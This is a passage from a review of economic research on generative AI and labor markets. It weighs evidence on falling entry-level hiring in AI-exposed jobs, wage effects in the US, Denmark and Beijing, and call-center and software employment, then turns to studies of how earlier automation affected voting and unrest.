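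*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from unemployment insurance records. The risk of receiving unemployment benefits began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022 and leveled off after ChatGPT's release. The change followed interest rates closely. When the analysis allowed for a stronger response to rates in exposed occupations, the period after ChatGPT's release added almost no explanatory power.

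The unemployment claims and the payroll study conflict less than they appear to, because experienced workers make most claims and the payroll study also finds little change for them. The dispute is over young people who were not hired, and they often can't claim unemployment benefits. To include them, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT's release, the graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were already entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a wider problem for graduates. But the job records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the latest widening of the gap.

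Another of their findings fits an AI explanation better. Before December 2022, graduates whose first jobs were in more exposed occupations earned more, and afterward that advantage shrank by about 70 percent. But the salaries are estimates from a data company's model, and the payroll records show no such change in starting pay.

### How the payroll researchers answered

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) partly conceded the point about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they controlled for everything that affected a whole firm in a given month, the decline among exposed young workers became statistically clear only in 2024. They now think other factors caused at least some of the earlier decline.

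They did not accept the interest rate explanation. Construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI, are among the most sensitive to interest rates by an existing measure. Controlling for this measure left the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 percentage points. The measure is based on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could miss how expensive borrowing affected software companies in 2022. A simpler and more persuasive argument is that the gap kept growing until mid-2026, even though interest rates had stabilized and then fallen.

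Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the interest-rate explanation in another way. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut junior employment more than other firms when the central bank unexpectedly tightened policy. This weakens the interest-rate explanation but does not rule it out, because that period had no rate increase as large and fast as the one in 2022 and 2023.

Another possible explanation is that firms hired heavily for office work during the pandemic and then corrected. By mid-2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by about the time ChatGPT appeared. A correction alone would not explain the remaining 17, which took exposed young workers well below their original relative position.

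Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that the decline started early because firms acted on expectations. If an employer thinks AI will soon do a junior's work, not hiring is cheaper than hiring now and laying someone off later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and mid-2023. Such expectations could explain a decline that began in early 2023, but not one that began in spring 2022. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. If firms stopped hiring because they overestimated AI, some of the lost jobs could come back.

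### Education, remote work and national surveys

Controlling for education weakens the payroll result more than controlling for interest rates does. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap fell to 9 points. When they added controls for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

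It is hard to say which figure is right. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is the better estimate. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is better. Problems specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation, because the most exposed young workers also lost ground in occupations where few people have degrees, such as clerical jobs.

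Young people's difficulties extend beyond exposed jobs. Employment rates have lagged for young adults at every level of education, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes the problem to a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which people with jobs keep them and newcomers struggle to find them. Remote work may also make employers reluctant to take on beginners who need supervision. Axios reported that New York Fed economists concluded remote work had "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for remote work changed their estimates little, but another team, using LinkedIn data, found that it explained much of the pattern.

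National surveys show a weaker decline than ADP's payroll records do. In the American Community Survey, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell only 2 percentage points behind those in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers gaining. The Census Bureau changed how it weighted the survey in 2024, which may explain some of this. ADP's sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

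The monthly Current Population Survey shows a change in the same direction as the ADP data, but a small one. The Dallas Fed reports that the share of employed young workers who were in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. The share fell mainly because fewer people moved straight from outside the workforce into a job, as graduates do, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*.

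Government records that cover most employers provide stronger support. Using these records, Tucker (2026) found in *You’re (not) Hired* that AI-exposed industries made fewer early-career hires across most sectors. Hiring fell right after ChatGPT's release, though some trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic. The records identify industries, not occupations, so they can't show whether the missing hires would have been in AI-exposed occupations.

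Hiring of young people for exposed jobs has clearly fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain. AI probably caused little of it before 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of what has happened since 2024, because the gap has outlasted both the pandemic correction and the rise in interest rates, and is largest where people use AI to automate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

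### Evidence from other countries

Other countries had different interest rates, tax changes and pandemic policies, so similar patterns there would strengthen the case that AI is the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues that compared workers at the same employers. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly.

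Humlum and Vestergaard also found falling employment among early-career workers in Denmark, but workplaces that adopted AI were not responsible for the decline, as Iscenko and Curto Millet point out. The result is important because Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used AI instead of inferring it from exposure scores or job advertisements.

Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that Canadian employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI (*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). Growth was weaker among younger workers and among the less educated, who tend to have less exposed jobs. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. *The Weakest Link* attributes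 more than 89 percent of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job loss. Canada therefore has the same hiring problem as the United States, but there is little sign that AI is causing it.

French evidence is more about employers' plans than about young workers. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Genre and Parpais report that firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

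### Why experience might protect workers

If AI is part of the cause, it may affect a 23-year-old programmer and spare a 45-year-old one because they rely on different kinds of knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest. Codified knowledge is written down and taught, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which client will tolerate a delay. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which language models also learn from textbooks.

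Researchers scored occupations on codified knowledge, using measures such as required schooling, and on tacit knowledge, using measures such as required work experience. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations that relied on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that relied on tacit knowledge. Only the result for experienced workers held up after controlling for the share of college graduates, so it is hard to tell whether codified knowledge puts young workers at risk or whether graduates are in a general slump.

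Language models learn some tacit knowledge from examples, as the customer support assistant did from the best agents' chats, so tacit knowledge is not a permanent barrier to automation. Experience probably protects workers best when little of it is recorded in writing, or when the job includes responsibility for the result. As companies record more meetings and give AI agents access to more of their files, experience may protect workers less.

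### What fewer entry-level jobs could do to training

Junior workers often learn by doing simple work that needs doing anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger give debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples. They cite a model by Garicano and Rayo in which juniors in effect exchange such work for training, and AI can make this exchange collapse.

Suppose a trainee lawyer costs a firm $100,000 a year, including the time partners spend teaching, and does document review that the firm could buy elsewhere for $90,000. The firm loses $10,000 a year on the trainee and hopes to recover it later. If AI can review the documents for $20,000, the annual loss rises to $80,000. The firm could still recover that from a lawyer who stayed for many years, but a trained lawyer can leave for a rival that paid nothing for the training. Each firm then has a reason to let others train people, even if all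 firms will need experienced lawyers later.

A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce a firm's supply of senior staff. If a firm promotes three of every ten juniors after six years, halving junior hiring today would not affect promotions until the seventh year, when they would also fall by half. In Ide and Marandon-Carlhian's model of the whole economy, automating entry-level work means that fewer beginners learn tacit knowledge from experts, which could slow long-run growth.

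Nobody has yet observed such a shortage, and some evidence suggests it may not happen. New customer support agents improved much faster with an AI assistant, and agents who had used it kept some of the gain during outages. Firms might therefore be able to produce the same number of experts in fewer years or from fewer juniors. Faster training would not help people who never get hired, however, and early jobs affect lifetime earnings. It is also unclear whether a junior who supervises an AI agent learns as much as one who does the work, since most participants in the Argentine email experiment lost much of their advantage once they no longer had the assistant.

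### A divide within occupations

Earlier computerization divided workers mainly by occupation. Bookkeepers, for example, were in a shrinking, middle-paid occupation whether they were 25 or 50. The recent divide is between younger and older workers in the same occupation, and it affects well-paid fields such as software development as well as clerical jobs.

In the 1980s, the college wage premium grew most among the least experienced workers, which suggests that employers were especially keen to hire recent graduates. Since 2022, however, recent graduates have had the most trouble getting into AI-exposed occupations.

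The tasks affected by AI and by earlier computerization are more alike than the workers affected. Much junior office work follows fairly explicit procedures, even in well-paid professions, and Hosseini and Lichtinger describe it as routine but mentally demanding. Computers automated routine work that made up whole occupations, while AI may be automating the routine work that remained in the first few years of professional careers.

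A chart of employment by occupational pay can miss a shift from younger to older workers within an occupation. If a company replaces 4 of its 20 young programmers with 4 older ones, the number of programmers stays the same, and their average pay rises even though nobody has had a raise. The change would appear on the chart only when the young people who missed out took other jobs. Low-paid employment would grow if they went to work in shops and restaurants, as it did when graduates moved down the job ladder after 2000, while middle-paid employment would grow if they went into the building trades.

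## Employment and pay across the wage distribution since 2022

Workers in their early twenties make up only 7.4 percent of the employees in ADP's sample, so even a steep fall in their employment hardly affects the total. Across workers of all ages, employment in AI-exposed jobs has grown slightly more slowly than in other jobs since late 2022. The evidence on pay is more contested. Two American studies find that pay in exposed jobs has fallen behind, while a detailed Danish study finds that using AI has no effect on pay. Most researchers sort jobs by exposure to AI instead of by wage, so there is little direct evidence on whether middle-wage employment is shrinking again.

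### Employment and unemployment

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed fifth. By April 2026, total growth was about 4 percent and 7 percent, respectively. These figures come from 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period, so they leave out jobs at new companies.

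This comparison also depends on the starting year. Broady and colleagues found that employment in the occupations best suited to Microsoft's Copilot grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while employment in the least suited ones fell slightly. But their yearly figures imply that from 2022 to 2024, employment grew by only about 2 percent in the best-suited occupations and by nearly 6 percent in the least suited. Each group contains fewer than 40 occupations.

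EIG's Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that between 2022 and early 2025 the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers did not become more likely to leave the labor force or to switch to less exposed occupations. With two of the five exposure measures, however, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

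The least exposed workers in these data are also less educated and worse paid, so unemployment rose most toward the bottom of the pay scale. A general slowdown in hiring would explain this more easily than language models would. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that employers may be responding to AI by leaving posts unfilled. If so, unemployment is a poor measure of AI's effect, because workers who stay in their old jobs when they can't find better ones aren't counted as unemployed.

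### The pace of occupational change

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, tested this by comparing the years since ChatGPT's release with the years after 1984 and 1996, which they treat as the starts of commercial computing and the commercial internet. Brookings describes the recent pace of change as similar to both earlier periods, with no acceleration since ChatGPT's release.

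The first report covered 33 months, and its authors summarized it in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Later updates reached much the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Budget Lab had found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed for longer. The latest analysis, from October 14, 2026, again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

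A common way to measure the pace of occupational change is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halve the total. The result does not show which occupations grew. Suppose low-, middle- and high-paid jobs start with 30, 40 and 30 percent of employment. If the shares become 24, 38 and 38 percent, the measure is 8. If they become 33, 45 and 22 percent, it is also 8, even though high-paid jobs grew in the first case and shrank in the second.

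Earlier job polarization was slow. In the data of Goos and colleagues, middling occupations in Western Europe lost about half a percentage point of employment share a year. At that rate, four years of AI would have reduced their share by about two points. An ordinary pace of change rules out a sudden collapse of office work, but it is also what one would expect if AI were repeating job polarization.

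### Danish workers who use chatbots

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark in late 2024 to survey chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

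Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent if it did not. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT. Since its release, the earnings and hours of users and non-users have moved together so closely that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gain in earnings. Almost 98 percent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

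Economists faced a similar problem when they studied computers and pay. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that Americans who used computers at work earned more than those who did not. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found that Germans who used pencils at work also earned more, which suggested that the pay gap arose because well-paid people tended to have desk jobs.

In an earlier version of the Danish study, *Large Language Models* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard put average time savings at 3 percent. If users' pay had risen by as much, the study should have detected it. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking AI-written text or, for teachers, detecting homework written with AI. About 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks at workplaces that supported chatbot use, compared with about 8 percent at workplaces that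 did not.

Danish chatbot users became more likely to switch occupations, especially into IT support and office work, which do not require a license. From November 2022 to December 2024, the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. This fits the idea that AI makes some jobs easier to enter, though people who had just changed jobs may also have turned to chatbots because the work was new to them. The switchers were too few to raise chatbot users' average pay.

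Humlum and Vestergaard's study is strong evidence that using a chatbot did not raise or lower a person's pay by much compared with colleagues who didn't use one, but it is weaker evidence about whole occupations. For example, two accountants might each earn $50 an hour before one starts using AI. If AI makes accounting less scarce and both wages fall to $48, the gap between them is still zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think such occupation-wide losses are small, because the 11 occupations they studied have steadily accounted for about 20 percent of all Danish hours and earnings.

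### Pay in exposed American jobs

Comparing occupations with one another could detect a loss that AI users and non-users share. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses official US wage statistics to compare occupations within industries that employ many office workers, such as finance and professional services. Between 2022 and 2025, median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by 4.9 percent relative to occupations at the 10th percentile in the same industry. Employment did not clearly change.

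Starting pay fell further and was 10.8 percent lower by mid-2026 on the same comparison, according to data from Revelio Labs, which compiles online résumés and job advertisements. Employers can offer less to new staff more easily than they can cut the pay of existing staff, so an effect should appear in starting pay first. The decline was about 7.5 percent for junior posts and 3 percent for mid-level ones, with no clear decline for senior posts. Pay fell at least as much for junior staff over 40 as for those in their twenties, so the effect seems to depend more on rank than on age.

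Azar and colleagues think workers lost bargaining power because they had fewer other jobs to go to. Direct moves from one employer to another fell by 2.8 percentage points more in highly exposed jobs, equal to more than a quarter of the earlier rate. The reverse happened to low-paid workers after the pandemic.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Azar and colleagues weight occupations to make the more and less exposed ones more comparable. The average decline in the official data is 4.6 percent with their preferred weights, about 1.3 percent without this adjustment, and about 7 percent with a different one. The official statistics also combine three years of survey answers, so they are a poor guide to year-to-year changes. ADP's payroll records, which show what firms paid, contain no comparable fall in starting pay among young hires.

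Recent graduates may have lost pay by going into lower-paying industries. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial earnings fell by 13 percent for graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, partly because more of them went into these industries.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, provide a rare estimate of AI's effects by wage level in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They report a 6.7 percent decline in "real wage growth" in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 percent among service workers, while top earners had no significant loss.

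If these estimates are right, AI is widening the gap between low-paid workers and everyone else. But the estimates for low-paid workers look too large. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary. They therefore seem to mean that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been, not growing 6.7 percent more slowly. By the same interpretation, exposed service workers would have lost almost a quarter of their pay, which other wage data should show clearly. Few low-paid occupations use Claude heavily, so a few unusual ones could explain the result.

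Usage data are another source of error. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) changed only which AI platform supplied the usage data for an employment analysis, and the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business services gave effects in opposite directions.

### Advertised pay in Beijing

In Beijing, the losses seem to have been in well-paid areas. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It used five language models to rate each kind of job's exposure to generative AI, then averaged the ratings by neighborhood. Exposure was highest in the technology and finance districts.

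He and colleagues then compared how advertised pay changed after 2022 in neighborhoods that had been more or less exposed to AI in 2018. They used exposure from 2018 so that the comparison would not depend on how employers later responded to AI. In neighborhoods with one standard deviation more exposure, advertised pay fell by about 13 percent relative to the others. When they randomly reassigned the exposure scores 500 times, only two reassignments produced a larger effect. The estimated decline was largest in 2023, at 17.5 percent, and by 2024 it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

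That timing does not fit well with an AI explanation, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only in August 2023. Average pay in the most exposed neighborhoods had also been falling since 2021, when the government was tightening its regulation of technology companies. He and colleagues control for that crackdown, the pandemic and the property slump, but it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of a downturn in the industries that cluster in the same districts. The number and kind of jobs advertised in a neighborhood can also change without anyone's pay changing.

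None of these studies measures the 90–50 and 50–10 ratios separately, so they can't establish whether AI is polarizing wages. Their findings also differ on who loses most. Azar and colleagues find the largest losses in junior positions, Edlich and Slok among the lowest-paid, and He and colleagues in neighborhoods with many highly educated workers.

### Call centers and clerical work

Clerical work is where AI could most directly continue what earlier software started. Broady and colleagues give figures for several such occupations from 2019 to 2024:

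| Occupation | Change in US employment | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −51 percent | +22 percent |
| Switchboard operators | −47 percent | +28 percent |
| Proofreaders | −33 percent | +22 percent |
| Brokerage clerks | −16 percent | +23 percent |
| New accounts clerks | −12 percent | +24 percent |
| Customer service representatives | −7 percent | +22 percent |

Consumer prices rose by about 23 percent over the same period, so pay in most of these jobs roughly kept up with inflation while employment fell. If the expertise models are right, machines probably took over much of the work. Automatic phone menus and online forms had been replacing switchboard operators and clerks for years, so the machines were not necessarily language models.

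*Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) found that employment in the most exposed occupations grew faster for men than for women, and that workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for much of the gap. This is consistent with a decline in clerical work, where most workers are women, but it does not show that AI caused the decline.

The break in timing is clearer in call centers. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

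Offshoring could explain part of the decline in call center jobs in rich countries. AI translation and other language tools make it easier to serve customers from abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly." But offshoring alone is a poor explanation for a worldwide fall, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila does not reduce the global total.

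The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing firms in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, around 60,000 more than the year before, according to the industry's own association. That total includes accounting, software and other office services as well as call centers, so it doesn't contradict Revelio Labs' figures. Revelio's count also relies on online profiles, which may miss more workers in poorer countries.

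In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call center workers who left went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Unlike the American clerks who moved into personal services, many of these workers took jobs that AI can also do, so they could lose their jobs again.

The effect on inequality also differs between countries. Answering customers' calls is a fairly low-paid office job in the United States, but in many poorer countries it has been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work, and losing these jobs could make it harder to reach the middle class.

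### Software development

Software developers are much better paid than call center agents, and AI can do at least as much of their work. So far, however, employment in the software industry appears to have stagnated more than shrunk. In the American publishing sector, which includes software companies, 36 percent of firms used AI by early 2025, the highest share in the information industry. Employment there rose quickly after the pandemic, then fell back and settled above its earlier level, according to EIG. In data processing and computing, where 35 percent of firms used AI, employment stopped growing in 2023. Overhiring during the pandemic could have produced the same pattern without AI.

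The evidence on developers' pay is mixed. Using data from Revelio Labs, Azar and colleagues found that the link between AI exposure and falling starting pay was about twice as strong in the information industry as in professional services. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear effect on the pay of Danish developers who used chatbots, although developers reported some of the largest time savings.

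Demand may explain why call centers are shrinking while software employment has mostly stopped growing. A customer with a billing problem needs only one answer, even if answers become cheaper to provide. But when software becomes cheaper, companies can commission programs they could not afford before. If that extra demand runs out and software jobs decline, the losses would be at the top of the pay scale, unlike those from earlier computerization.

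### How long the effects could take to appear

Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had bought computers but had not yet reorganized their work around them. Something similar may be happening with AI. In the Danish survey, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks were for fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use.

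Today's employment data could be as misleading about where AI will eventually reduce employment as early data were about computers. If commercial computing began in 1984, four years after ChatGPT's release corresponds to 1988. A chart of American employment growth by wage level drawn that year would have shown upgrading, with faster growth in higher-paid jobs. The U shape, with faster growth in both low-paid and high-paid jobs than in the middle, appeared only in the 1990s.

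Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that workers and firms have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, so the delay may be shorter this time. But much of the evidence predates agents that can routinely complete a day's work. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the official US wage data end in 2025.

Humlum and Vestergaard observed who uses AI but surveyed only exposed occupations. The American studies cover a wider range of jobs, but researchers mostly have to guess who uses AI. More years of the same data would not fix these limitations. To test for polarization, researchers would need to follow the same people's AI use, occupations and pay for several years, and include cleaners and electricians as well as clerks and programmers.

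## How earlier automation affected votes and unrest

Changes in jobs and pay can affect politics even when they are too small to stand out in national statistics. Political instability can take at least three forms. Voters may move to radical or anti-system parties, which reject the established parties or the institutions those parties run. People may turn to violence, such as riots, arson or attacks on machines. Or they may lose trust in government and other institutions. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others, because a radical party can win seats in an orderly election, and someone who no longer trusts the government may not vote.

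Most research on automation and politics is about votes, and much of it concerns robots that do manual work in factories rather than the computers that replaced clerks. The best evidence on violence comes from English farms in the 1830s.

### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

To find out whether robots affect votes, researchers need to know how exposed each voter is to automation, and a voter's current job is a poor guide. A man may deliver parcels because a robot replaced him at a car factory, or because the factory had stopped hiring before he left school. Either way, a measure based on his current job would count him as unaffected.

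Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided this problem in a study of 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the years before robots spread. They combined those estimates with how easily machines can do each job and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. Suppose a young man without a degree would have had a 40 percent chance of factory work, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 60 percent chance of shop work, with a score of 0.3. His weighted average score is 0.5 whatever job he has now, and his exposure is higher in years when his country installs robots quickly.

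Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than voters at the 25th, according to a summary from Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. That is a large gap given that average support for these parties in the sample was only about 5 percent. Exposure varies less within a single region. In Lombardy in 2006, the gap between the most and least exposed voters was just over 3 points. It was as much as 6.5 points in northern France in 2002, where exposure was more unequal.

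A country's economic troubles could affect both its robot purchases and its elections. In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries, and again found more support for the radical right among exposed voters. The exposure score still depends partly on personal characteristics such as education. If less educated men in industrial regions moved to the right for some other reason while robots were spreading, that shift could appear in the results as an effect of robots.

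### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared 3,108 American counties. They measured how much the Republican share of the two-party vote changed between 2012 and 2016, and how quickly robots were spreading in the industries where local people worked. The table compares a county at the 75th percentile of robot exposure with one at the 25th:

| What the estimate takes into account | Extra Republican gain, in percentage points |
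|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.33 |
| Local population, industries, trade and routine jobs | 0.82 |
| The same, comparing only counties in the same state | 0.36 |
| The same, with exposure predicted from local industries in 1980 | 0.86 |

The last estimate uses the industries of 1980 because they can't reflect local troubles that began shortly before the election. All four figures are small next to the average county's shift of 5.9 points toward the Republicans. Frey and colleagues also predicted exposure from robot adoption in ten European countries, but the resulting estimate was too imprecise to be useful when they compared only counties in the same state.

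They then calculated what would have happened if robot exposure had grown 95 percent less. Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the Electoral College, by 278 votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percent of the vote, and without it she would have lost the election even with Michigan and Wisconsin. The calculation also uses the last estimate in the table, and with the smaller within-state estimate, Donald Trump would have lost only Michigan. The study is reasonable evidence that robots moved some votes, but weak evidence that they decided the election. Trump was also the candidate of a major party, so many of his voters were regular Republicans rather than people rejecting the party system.

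In their review *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) point out another limitation of robot studies. More than 70 percent of the robots in the standard international data are in the car industry, so researchers could mistake the effects of other problems in car-making regions for effects of robots. They also cite studies that measure exposure to automation by routine work instead of robots, and these too find more support for populist parties among exposed workers. In one of these studies, by Jane Gingrich, routine workers were also more likely to vote for the mainstream left.

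### Import competition as a comparison

Trade is a useful comparison because it can also destroy factory jobs. In *Importing Political Polarization*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied American elections from 2000 to 2016 in places with different levels of competition from Chinese imports. They found "strong though not definitive evidence" that areas exposed to this competition realigned politically, starting before the 2016 election.

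In congressional elections, exposed districts with a white majority tended to replace moderates with conservative Republicans, while those with a non-white majority tended to replace them with liberal Democrats, according to a summary of *Importing Political Polarization*. The same kind of economic loss therefore pushed voters in opposite directions, which a study of one party's average vote could miss. In presidential elections, Autor and colleagues found that more exposed counties shifted toward the Republican candidate.

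European voters have reacted to robots and imports in similar ways, although the economic effects differ. Colantone said in Bocconi University's summary that imports led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that buy robots tend to be successful. In principle, governments can tax those firms to help the people who lose out.

### Workers who fear losing status

Many people in shrinking occupations never lose their jobs. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, notes that routine work still accounts for about 25 to 30 percent of employment in rich democracies, and that it shrinks mainly because more people leave it and fewer enter. A machine operator may keep the same job and the same pay for 20 years while the department shrinks from 40 people to 15 and neighbors with degrees pull ahead. The operator has not become poor, but the job brings less respect and fewer prospects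 than it once did.

Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom over several years to see how their politics changed with their careers. Routine workers who held on to their threatened jobs were especially likely to support right-wing populist parties. Those who became unemployed tended to stop voting. Kurer concludes that a sense of falling behind others, rather than poverty or unemployment, drives support for these parties.

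Two other studies had similar findings. *The “Losers of Automation”* (Im, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) found that support for the radical right in 11 West European countries was higher among workers threatened by automation who were "just about managing" on their income. Gallego and Kurer note that the study found no such effect among people who were already struggling. *Dualization and electoral realignment* (Häusermann, 2020) found that manufacturing workers with relatively secure jobs were behind the rise of right-wing populist parties. Unemployment and insecure work were most common among service workers, who mostly did not vote.

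If this is right, the unemployment rate is a poor guide to support for radical parties. A wave of layoffs could reduce these parties' vote by turning threatened workers into nonvoters. But researchers have rarely studied when automation leads people to stop voting instead of switching parties, and Gallego and Kurer treat it as an open question. Workers who keep a threatened job may also differ from those who lose one in ways that Kurer's data don't capture.

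Among voters surveyed in 15 European countries, those who thought technology threatened their own job were more likely to vote for left-wing parties and less likely to vote for the populist right, while those who worried about the threat to workers in general were more likely to vote for the populist right. People who expect to lose their job may want better unemployment benefits, which the left usually offers. Worry about workers in general may be closer to the fear of losing status that Kurer describes. In countries without a populist left party, however, the link between personal fear and left-wing voting depends heavily on whether the analysis accounts for voters' general ideology.

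These results seem to conflict with Kurer's, since the machine operator's own job is at risk. One possible explanation is that workers in a shrinking occupation do not necessarily expect to lose their own jobs. Someone close to retirement may expect to keep working until then and still resent the occupation's decline.

### Voters who gain

Computers also raised many people's pay. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers over time and compared their votes with their industries' investment in computers and software. This investment brought many skilled workers modest, gradual pay rises. These workers became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when the center-right was in power.

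Because some voters gain from automation, it is hard to work out its effect on the national vote from differences between voters. Suppose automation makes half of all voters 2 percentage points more likely to support a radical party and the other half, who gain from it, 1.5 points less likely. The gap between the two halves grows by 3.5 points, but the party's share of the total vote rises by only 0.25 points.

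A study of German regions by Schöll and Kurer, also covered in Gallego and Kurer's review, suggests that such offsets can be large. Regions that adopted more robots or computers lost routine and manufacturing jobs but gained more jobs in services and nonroutine office work. People in the growing occupations tend to hold more progressive views, so the net change may have helped left-wing parties such as the Greens more than anti-establishment ones. Regional averages can still hide people who lost out and are angry, so Anelli and colleagues studied individuals.

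### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Captain Swing riots broke out in Kent, in southeast England, in August 1830. Over the next two years, they spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

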